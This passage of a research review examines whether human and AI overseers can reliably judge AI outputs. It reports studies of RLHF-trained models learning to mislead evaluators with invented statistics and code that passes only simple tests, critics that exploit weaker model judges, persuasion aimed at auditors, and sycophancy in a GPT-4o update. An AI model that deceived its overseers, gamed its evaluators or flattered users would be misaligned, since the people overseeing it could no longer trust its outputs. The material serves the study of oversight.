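| Task and method | No false answers | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
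|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, baseline | 96% | 68% | 35% | 29% |
| Balancing a pole, batch cutting | 93% | 92% | 88% | 75% |
| Walking, baseline | 94% | 89% | 85% | 59% |
| Walking, batch cutting | 97% | 93% | 95% | 88% |
| Standing up, baseline | 51% | 41% | 40% | 33% |
| Standing up, batch cutting | 64% | 70% | 56% | 51% |

In these runs γ was set to the true share of false answers, which a developer wouldn't know. A separate test on the walking task, with 20% of answers false, suggests guessing high is safer. Performance dropped sharply when γ was set to 0 but suffered little when it was set to 30%. Xie and colleagues expect a higher γ to require more comparisons, since each batch then removes fewer candidates.

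The limit on false answers applies to every batch, not to the average, which makes it hard for a person to meet. If someone errs independently on 20% of comparisons, a batch of ten contains more than two errors 32% of the time. The walking task used 120 batches, so the true reward function would almost certainly be discarded at some point. Larger batches with some slack are much safer. At the same error rate, fewer than 1% of batches of 100 answers would exceed a limit of 30 false ones.

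The proof also shows only that the true reward function is kept, and it holds even when γ = 1 and no reward function is ever removed. The bound on the number of comparisons applies only when the overseer's answers are true. The simulated overseer's errors were random, so the experiments didn't test consistent mistakes, which a wrong reward function can reproduce.

### Misjudging the learner

An overseer who knows the task perfectly can still teach badly if they misunderstand how the learner works. In *machine teaching*, a teacher chooses a short list of examples for a learner, and most early theory assumed that the teacher knew exactly how the learner worked. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) studied teachers who lack this knowledge. Their learner gives each candidate rule a score, cuts the score by a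 fraction η whenever the rule gets an example wrong, and picks a rule with probability proportional to its score.

Errors in the teacher's estimates of the learner's starting scores have a limited effect. If every estimate is within 20% of the true score and the teacher aims for an error rate of 5%, the learner's final error rate is at most 7.5%. But for any error in η, however small, there is some task on which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time.

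Devidze and colleagues found that stopping at the wrong time caused most of the teaching failures, and suggested checking the learner's actual progress, as machine coaching already does. For example, suppose a learner starts out favouring a wrong rule by 1,000 to 1, and the teacher thinks each example cuts the rule's score by 90%. The teacher stops after five examples, believing the learner now has a 1% chance of using the rule. If each example really cuts the score by half, the odds are still 31 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule.

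### Weaker models as judges

In debate experiments, the simulated overseer is usually a language model less capable than the ones it judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. In the baseline, called *consultancy*, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

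They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 44%.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
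| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |

The gap in ability between the two models is about nine points in each of the first two pairs, yet the critic helped in only one of them, so the gap doesn't explain the results. (With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pair fell to 7.3 points.) In the three pairs where debate worked, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy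 but only 31% under debate, where it tended to summarise the arguments instead. Because the better critic and the checking judge occurred together in all three successful pairs and were both absent in the other two, these five pairs don't show which matters more.

Later rounds of debate, which the theory relies on heavily, added almost nothing here. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate 94–99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger. This happened in all four games tested, though debate held up best.

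The most recent results are less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Eight weaker models chose between the claims before and after reading the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, the only significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debate, which could be chance, and from 84% to 77% after consultancy, which probably wasn't. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. People who read the same kind of debate improved.

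Several of the larger judges were already right about 85–93% of the time, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little. Carro and colleagues also inferred the gap between debaters and judges from general leaderboards rather than measuring it on these claims. To test judges that started out wrong, they instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose correctly 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. A model that keeps the false belief may only be following the instruction, so these figures are weak evidence about how debate affects a sincere mistake.

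Panels of judges helped only when they combined different models. After discussion, judges' accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven drawn from several models, but fell from 51% to 48% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The accuracy of majority votes among the copies stayed close to 50%, but Carro and colleagues had given the false belief to the majority in half of the panels, so a vote could hardly have done much better.

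### Training against a model judge

A judge that can assess a finished model may fail with one that trains on its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI model's verdicts instead of human feedback.) The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 67% of the test problems itself and didn't change during training. The model in training belonged to the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class. Its score started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

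When the judge saw only the model's solution, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even as the judge's approval kept rising. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held for much longer, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate with a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the solution-only judge and training on correct answers. An even weaker judge failed sooner, but letting the model reply to the critic made up for this.

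Part of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so by any given step the model had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses. The protocol is also much simpler than prover-estimator debate, and the result doesn't test the theorem about that protocol.

Debate also gave the critic a reason to exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues corrected this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in some way. The limit also restricts an honest critic, which may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake to a weaker judge.

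## Studies of what people accept

Studies with people can show how often real overseers break a theorem's assumptions and whether its conclusion holds anyway.

### Training a robot with mistaken feedback

Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, recruited people online to train a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares with a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. After each step, the trainer clicked a button to rate the move good or bad. The robot started with a list of candidate tasks written in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. One candidate was "eventually reach the charger", and another was "stay off the table until you reach the charger". The robot counted how many clicks contradicted each candidate. It chose steps that split the leading candidates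 as evenly as possible, and at the end of the lesson it kept the candidates that the fewest clicks had contradicted.

Their Theorem 1 states that a learner can identify the right task in a feasible number of steps if the trainer makes at most n mistakes. In the proof, the learner carries out each candidate task 2n + 1 times. A wrong candidate leads to at least one bad move each time, and the trainer can overlook this at most n times, so it collects at least n + 1 strikes, while the right candidate collects at most n. If it takes m steps to tell the tasks apart, the proof allows error rates below 1/(2m), or 12.5% for four steps. Theorem 3 extends the result to complicated missions if the trainer can break a mission into lessons that each make a simple change to earlier ones.

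Twenty people took part in each of two studies. In the first, they taught the robot four simple tasks. In the second, each person taught it three of five missions, such as patrolling between the table and the fridge, after seeing an example of how to split a mission into lessons. Across all sessions, 4,739 of 14,505 clicks (32.7%) were wrong. The proof requires an error rate below 25%, even when two steps are enough to tell the tasks apart. Only 63.4% of the lesson plans contained all the steps the mission needed. Yet at least 60% of trainers succeeded on each of the five missions, so people did much better than the theory gives reason to expect.

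One likely explanation is that the proof allows for the worst possible mistakes, whereas many real mistakes cancel out. If a trainer errs at random on 32.7% of clicks, after 15 clicks on which two candidates disagree, the right one will have fewer strikes about 92% of the time. Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage. One of the simple tasks was to start at the fridge and stay there. When the robot started somewhere else, some trainers praised it for approaching the fridge, and it failed to learn the task. These trainers were rewarding progress, but the theorem assumes that trainers judge each step only by whether it fits the task.

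The success rate can also include robots that missed part of the task. Wang and colleagues counted a robot as successful if an ideal trainer would approve at least 90% of its steps. The two charger tasks above are 98% similar by this measure, so a robot that never learned to stay off the table would pass. Each lesson ended with the trainer confirming that the robot had learned it, so the trainers who failed, up to 40% on a mission, had approved a robot that fell short even of this standard.

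No participant trained the robot with a rival method, so the studies don't show that this method suits people better. In simulations, two earlier methods needed far more feedback than this one on the simple tasks, especially when some of the feedback was wrong, and they learned none of the missions.

### Safety limits learned from corrections

In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a person pushes the robot in a better direction instead of only clicking when it makes a bad move. The robot uses the direction of each push, but not its force, to learn a safety limit, and plans the best movement that stays within that limit. The limit depends on a weighted sum of r known features. The robot starts with a box of possible weights, and each push removes the weights under which that push would have made the plan worse. The robot always tries the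 weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits into the remaining region, which guarantees that each push removes at least 1/r of the region's volume.

This limits how many corrections the robot can need. Suppose there are two features, the box is eight units wide in each direction, and any weights within 0.02 of the right ones are acceptable. The box is then 64/(π × 0.02²), or about 51,000, times as large as the target, so halving it 16 times is enough. (The paper gives a bound of 17.28 for this example, apparently because it leaves out π.) With simulated corrections, the robot needed about 12. If the box contains no acceptable weights, the robot's guesses drift to the edge of the box, and the program reports that the box is probably in the wrong place.

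The guarantee assumes that the person's limit lies inside the box, that the person corrects the robot before it becomes unsafe, and that the corrections on average improve the plan's balance of safety and cost. Fifteen students tried the method in two computer games, one with a drone that had to fly through a gate and one with a robot arm that had to reach through a slot. They then corrected a real arm by hand while it learned to pour water into a sink as it moved. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in each game, after about 16 corrections, and in 84.0% of trials with the real arm, after about seven. A trial failed if the student gave up or used too many corrections, which in the games meant more than 25.

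Xie and colleagues attribute most of the failures to corrections in the wrong direction. In one trial, a student pushed the drone up at the start, when it needed to go down, and never managed to correct the mistake. A wrong correction can permanently remove the right weights, because this method lacks the batch-cutting method's tolerance for mistakes. Noisy signals, delays and the caution of people new to robots may also have contributed to the failures with the real arm.

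The drone could succeed in a trial without having learned the whole limit. Every target lay above the gate, so the drone always climbed, and most corrections came near the gate's top edge. When Xie and colleagues averaged the weights the students had taught, the resulting safety boundary matched only the top edge. They expect a drone with this boundary to fail if its target is below the gate. The students had good reason to be satisfied with the flights they watched, but those flights didn't test the rest of the gate.

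### Explanations shown to experts

These robot trainers judged only behaviour, whereas Michael's theorem also covers the machine's reasons. In the Covid-19 study that Baskar and colleagues reanalysed, a radiologist judged both the machine's diagnoses and its explanations. Neural networks estimated how likely each X-ray was to show certain features, and a decision tree turned the estimates into a diagnosis. The explanation listed the steps the tree had taken. The table shows the radiologist's verdicts on 30 X-rays.

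| Radiologist's view of the explanation | Diagnosis judged correct | Diagnosis judged wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The radiologist never accepted an explanation for a diagnosis they thought was wrong. But the radiologist also decided which diagnoses were correct, so the table shows that one expert's verdicts were consistent but not that they were right. If the radiologist had accepted a wrong diagnosis because its explanation was convincing, the case would appear among the 17 in the first row.

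For one X-ray, the program ruled out Covid-19 and gave a low probability of opacification (cloudy areas in the lung) as one reason. The radiologist replied that the explanation left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid-19. The tree may have applied its rules correctly to a bad estimate from the network. If so, the radiologist noticed the kind of mistake that a coach in Michael's protocol cannot report.

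Experts can also stop objecting without agreeing. Baskar and colleagues examined logs of ACUITY, a tool that helps security experts write rules for detecting cyber-attacks. The expert enters an incident, the program proposes a rule to explain it, and the expert can accept the rule or object, for instance by giving a counterexample. In both sessions they describe, the expert objected once, the program revised its rule, and the expert then ended the session without choosing "accept". Baskar and colleagues note that the expert may have been satisfied or may still have disagreed. Both sessions would count as successes for Michael's learner.

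A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps people do the task themselves. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed calling a learning program "strong" if it could express what it had learned in a form people could understand, and "ultra-strong" if it could also teach them to perform better. Baskar and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ai and colleagues in which a program's logical rules improved people's predictions under some conditions, but other explanations in the same research were harmful. A person's approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it will help them.

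### Wrong answers that look right

Radiologists train for years in their task, but much of the feedback in RLHF comes from people with less expertise and little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on such feedback. They chose tasks with known answers so they could compare people's approval with the truth.

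In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could write and run tests. Participants didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

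Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from a public website where users compare replies from two chatbots. The other learned from people who had judged answers to this kind of question with no time limit.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | All answers misjudged, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
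|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, website ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed judges | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In all three cases approval rose while correctness barely changed, a pattern Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. When the reward came from untimed judges, people later misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. This shows that careful feedback in training doesn't prevent the problem, at least when the people who later check the model are in a hurry.

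The model learned to exploit particular weaknesses in its evaluators, which RLHF's usual formula doesn't account for because it allows only for random errors. Its arguments for wrong answers, which had often contradicted themselves before RLHF, became consistent, and its invented evidence became more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the student evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program was easier to recognize as wrong, even though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

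The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback because no person supplied the training reward. Wen and colleagues had found that students usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward agreed with the students' verdicts almost as closely as the students agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but a model trained on it would be expected to learn to get past simple tests.

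Carelessness among the evaluators doesn't explain the results. They used the full three minutes per question both before and after the model's RLHF training, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when checking the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two question-answering experiments and for 90% of the students, so the effect wasn't due to a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which made them more accurate and made their errors far less likely to mislead people. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

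The models were small and are now old, and the study didn't vary the time limits or the evaluators' skill, so its percentages may not apply to current systems or to unhurried experts. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than chance. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. An overseer therefore can't assume that a detector tested on deliberately trained deception will find misleading answers that arise by accident.

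A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar change in the language that models use. RLHF increased the share of replies with an evaluator's top rating to over 80%. On a test set about political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements) by 4.1%. These four figures measure how often the model used such language, not how often it misled anyone.

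### Overseers who change their minds

Wen's evaluators each read a finished answer. In coaching and debate, the overseer has a longer exchange with the machine, and the theorems assume that the overseer's standard of judgment stays fixed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that measured how much a written conversation can change what people think.

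In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a control group that chatted about something unrelated, elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and ordinary online workers by 4.7. The debaters had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. AI raised agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who at first opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

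The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. After a further eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across the groups of persuaders this number predicted very closely how far opinions moved.

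Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This is a problem for any protocol that relies on a judge to notice false statements without help. It also supports Kenton and colleagues' decision to limit the length of critiques.

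Unlike overseers, the participants in these conversations were giving opinions on policy, so there was no correct answer, and nobody had asked them to check the claims. They also heard only one side, whereas in a debate a second AI system can make just as many claims and point out the false ones. Debate helped the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment but not most of the AI judges, so people may be better judges than the simulated overseers that often replace them. It is less clear that debate would help against answers like those of Wen's trained models. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on debate and similar aids hasn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

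Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. These people would have given rather different responses after the conversation and months later, so a guarantee of conformance would have to specify which response counts.

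Persuasion can also affect what people do. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with harmful goals could use persuasion on the people responsible for auditing it, though none of their experiments tested this.

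### Correct answers that people reject

Researchers have found, across hundreds or thousands of judgements, that people accept convincing mistakes and that a conversation can change their minds. There is much less evidence that people weigh reasons the machine left out, since in these studies it comes from one radiologist and 30 X-rays. There is even less about the opposite mistake, rejecting something correct because it is unfamiliar.

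People do reject correct answers. Wen's evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers from the model trained with the reward from untimed judges, and accepted 65.1% of the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues calculated the 65.1% only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. If that rate applied to every wrong answer, and half of all answers were correct, the evaluators must have rejected about 52% of the correct ones. These figures don't show why, but three minutes may have been too short to find the relevant part of the passage.

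The claim that people reject explanations because they are unfamiliar rests mainly on argument rather than experiment. Michie suggested in 1982 that people can follow a machine's reasoning only if it fits within a "human window", set by how much a brain can store and calculate. People would be unable to tell a correct rule outside this window from nonsense. The coach in Michael's protocol objects to every unfamiliar rule, but real users might accept a new rule once they had seen the reason for it. To find out, researchers would have to show people correct explanations that differ only in familiarity and compare how often people accept them.

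## Evidence from systems in use

Developers of AI products run automatic tests and collect users' ratings, and in a few cases people have later examined the same outputs more carefully. None of these cases tests the kind of theorem described earlier, because nobody had proved a bound for the system involved. They do show that test results and later judgements can differ on a large scale, but they seldom show why, and the size of the difference in one product does not reliably predict its size in another.

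### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and writes a *patch*, a change to the project's code. The patch passes if it satisfies hidden tests, which check that the fault is repaired and that the rest of the code still works. In a real project, a *maintainer* would also read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the code.

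METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025 (METR, 2026). The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, which the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from models.

On average, the share of the models' patches that passed the tests was 35 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers would merge. But the maintainers also rejected about 32% of the human patches. METR treated this as noise in the maintainers' verdicts and divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24 points. These figures imply that out of 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests and 23 would have been merged, or 34 after the adjustment.

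The maintainers rejected some patches for wordy code or for not following the project's conventions, which the tests didn't cover. They rejected others for not solving the problem or for breaking other code, which the tests are meant to catch. Better tests could catch more of these failures, but ruling out wordy or unconventional code would need a different acceptability condition.

The rejected human patches are also a problem for the theory. Michael's feedback function always gives the same reply to the same answer, but these maintainers rejected about 15 of 47 patches that their own projects had accepted. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of these decisions were probably close.

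The models had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for one project to 43 for another, so even within this benchmark, one project's gap would have been a poor estimate of another's.

### Tests that reject correct code

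METR concentrated on patches that had passed. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined failures and found the opposite fault. Its o3 model attempted each problem 64 times, and at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

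In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working patch that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that had repaired three faults.

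The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to audit because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated earlier. The audit didn't check the 362 problems outside this selection. The selection also hid the fault that METR found. If a problem's tests let wrong patches through, o3 would appear to solve it consistently, and the problem would never reach the reviewers.

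OpenAI also found reason to distrust the scores because all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the problems or their original solutions from memory, sometimes word for word. A model that has memorized the expected function name can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. The guarantees from random testing hold only if the tester draws the cases after the model is fixed, and public problems that were in the training data don't meet this condition.

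OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public problems. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of the flagged problems to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of engineers, five to a problem, counted 249 (34.1%). The engineers also named tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main fault more often than the agents did (9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1%).

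The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the agents' count, only 72.6% of the problems were sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. Its solutions to those may still be correct, but we can't tell from the score alone.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

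OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

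Before OpenAI released the update, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's written standard for its models discourages sycophancy, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction and later said this was the wrong decision.

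A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the update. OpenAI also reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself, so even a separate guarantee for each change would have left the combination untested.

OpenAI's account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the ratings, so it can't establish how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. The explanation is plausible given the laboratory studies in which approval rose but correctness did not. But the account is a company's description of its own mistake, and it gives no figure for how often the model was sycophantic.

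### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics should be the easiest case, since a sound checker can guarantee that a proof is correct. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

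Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, all three were among the manuscripts without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

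Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. The 17 manuscripts make up about 2% of the release, but this counts only faults that somebody had noticed and OpenAI had acted on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His concern is the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

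Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement as written in Lean, but a person has to judge whether that is the statement they meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. It will therefore accept a proof that a − b is at least zero for all natural numbers a and b. The proof is valid, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction would take it for a proof of something false.

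The translation can also change the argument without changing the theorem. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. ChatGPT produced a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was sound.

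Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most prominent result, a September 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Another step has a different bound in Lean, proved by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

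The mismatch probably doesn't threaten the main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. Once someone has checked the Lean statement, a mathematician can rely on the Lean proof to establish that the theorem is true, but not to justify reusing the four-derivative estimate. The Lean proof thus guarantees the answer but not the reasons given for it, even though both can be stated exactly in mathematics.

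Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether any given program stops. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works for every text. A mathematician can still compare one theorem with its Lean version, although Bastounis and colleagues found comparing whole proofs delicate and very time-consuming.

A further risk is that the party making a claim may also write its formal version. For an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company helped formalise the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness. That makes clear who is accountable, but a reader still needs someone independent to compare the claim with its formal version.

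Human judgement has been slower and more mixed. As of October, the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that some of the texts were "AI slop" and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. He was criticising the writing, and a badly written proof may still be correct.

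People can also find results in a proof that go beyond its formal statement. In December, *New Scientist* reported that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, had noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs settles a harder problem in circuit complexity than the one the model had been given. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relays the report and stresses people's role in recognising and checking the result.

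On 26 October, OpenAI claimed that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. Outsiders have neither the proof nor a certificate to inspect. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until it is convinced the proof is correct.

### Safety cases

A proof checker could not show whether GPT-4o is sycophantic, because nobody has defined sycophancy as a mathematical property of a model. When a property has no such definition, a developer can write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

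Suppose a developer claims that a company can safely merge a model's patches without anyone reading them. The developer's safety case might divide this into three claims: the tests catch harmful patches, the test problems resemble the company's own work, and the model hasn't seen the answers. METR's maintainers found patches that passed the tests but broke other code, which counts against the first claim. Some models recited solutions from memory, which counts against the third. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

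Anyone who accepts a theorem's assumptions has to accept its conclusion. New evidence may show that the assumptions don't hold for some system, but the theorem remains true. In a safety case, people also have to judge whether each piece of evidence supports its claim and whether the claims together are enough. If reviewers are 95% confident in each of five necessary claims, the chance that all five are true may be as low as 75%. Calculations with those five claims also can't show whether reviewers have overlooked a sixth.

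A safety case can, however, include evidence about what a theorem has to assume, such as whether next year's inputs will resemble this year's. It can also use a theorem as one step. For example, a theorem could bound the chance that a bad model passes a random test, and the rest of the case could provide evidence that the tester drew from the right list of requirements.

A release process can also take account of doubts that nobody has quantified. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when trials with users look good. A tester's sense that a model is slightly off could then stop a release, but somebody at the company would still have to decide how much weight to give that impression.
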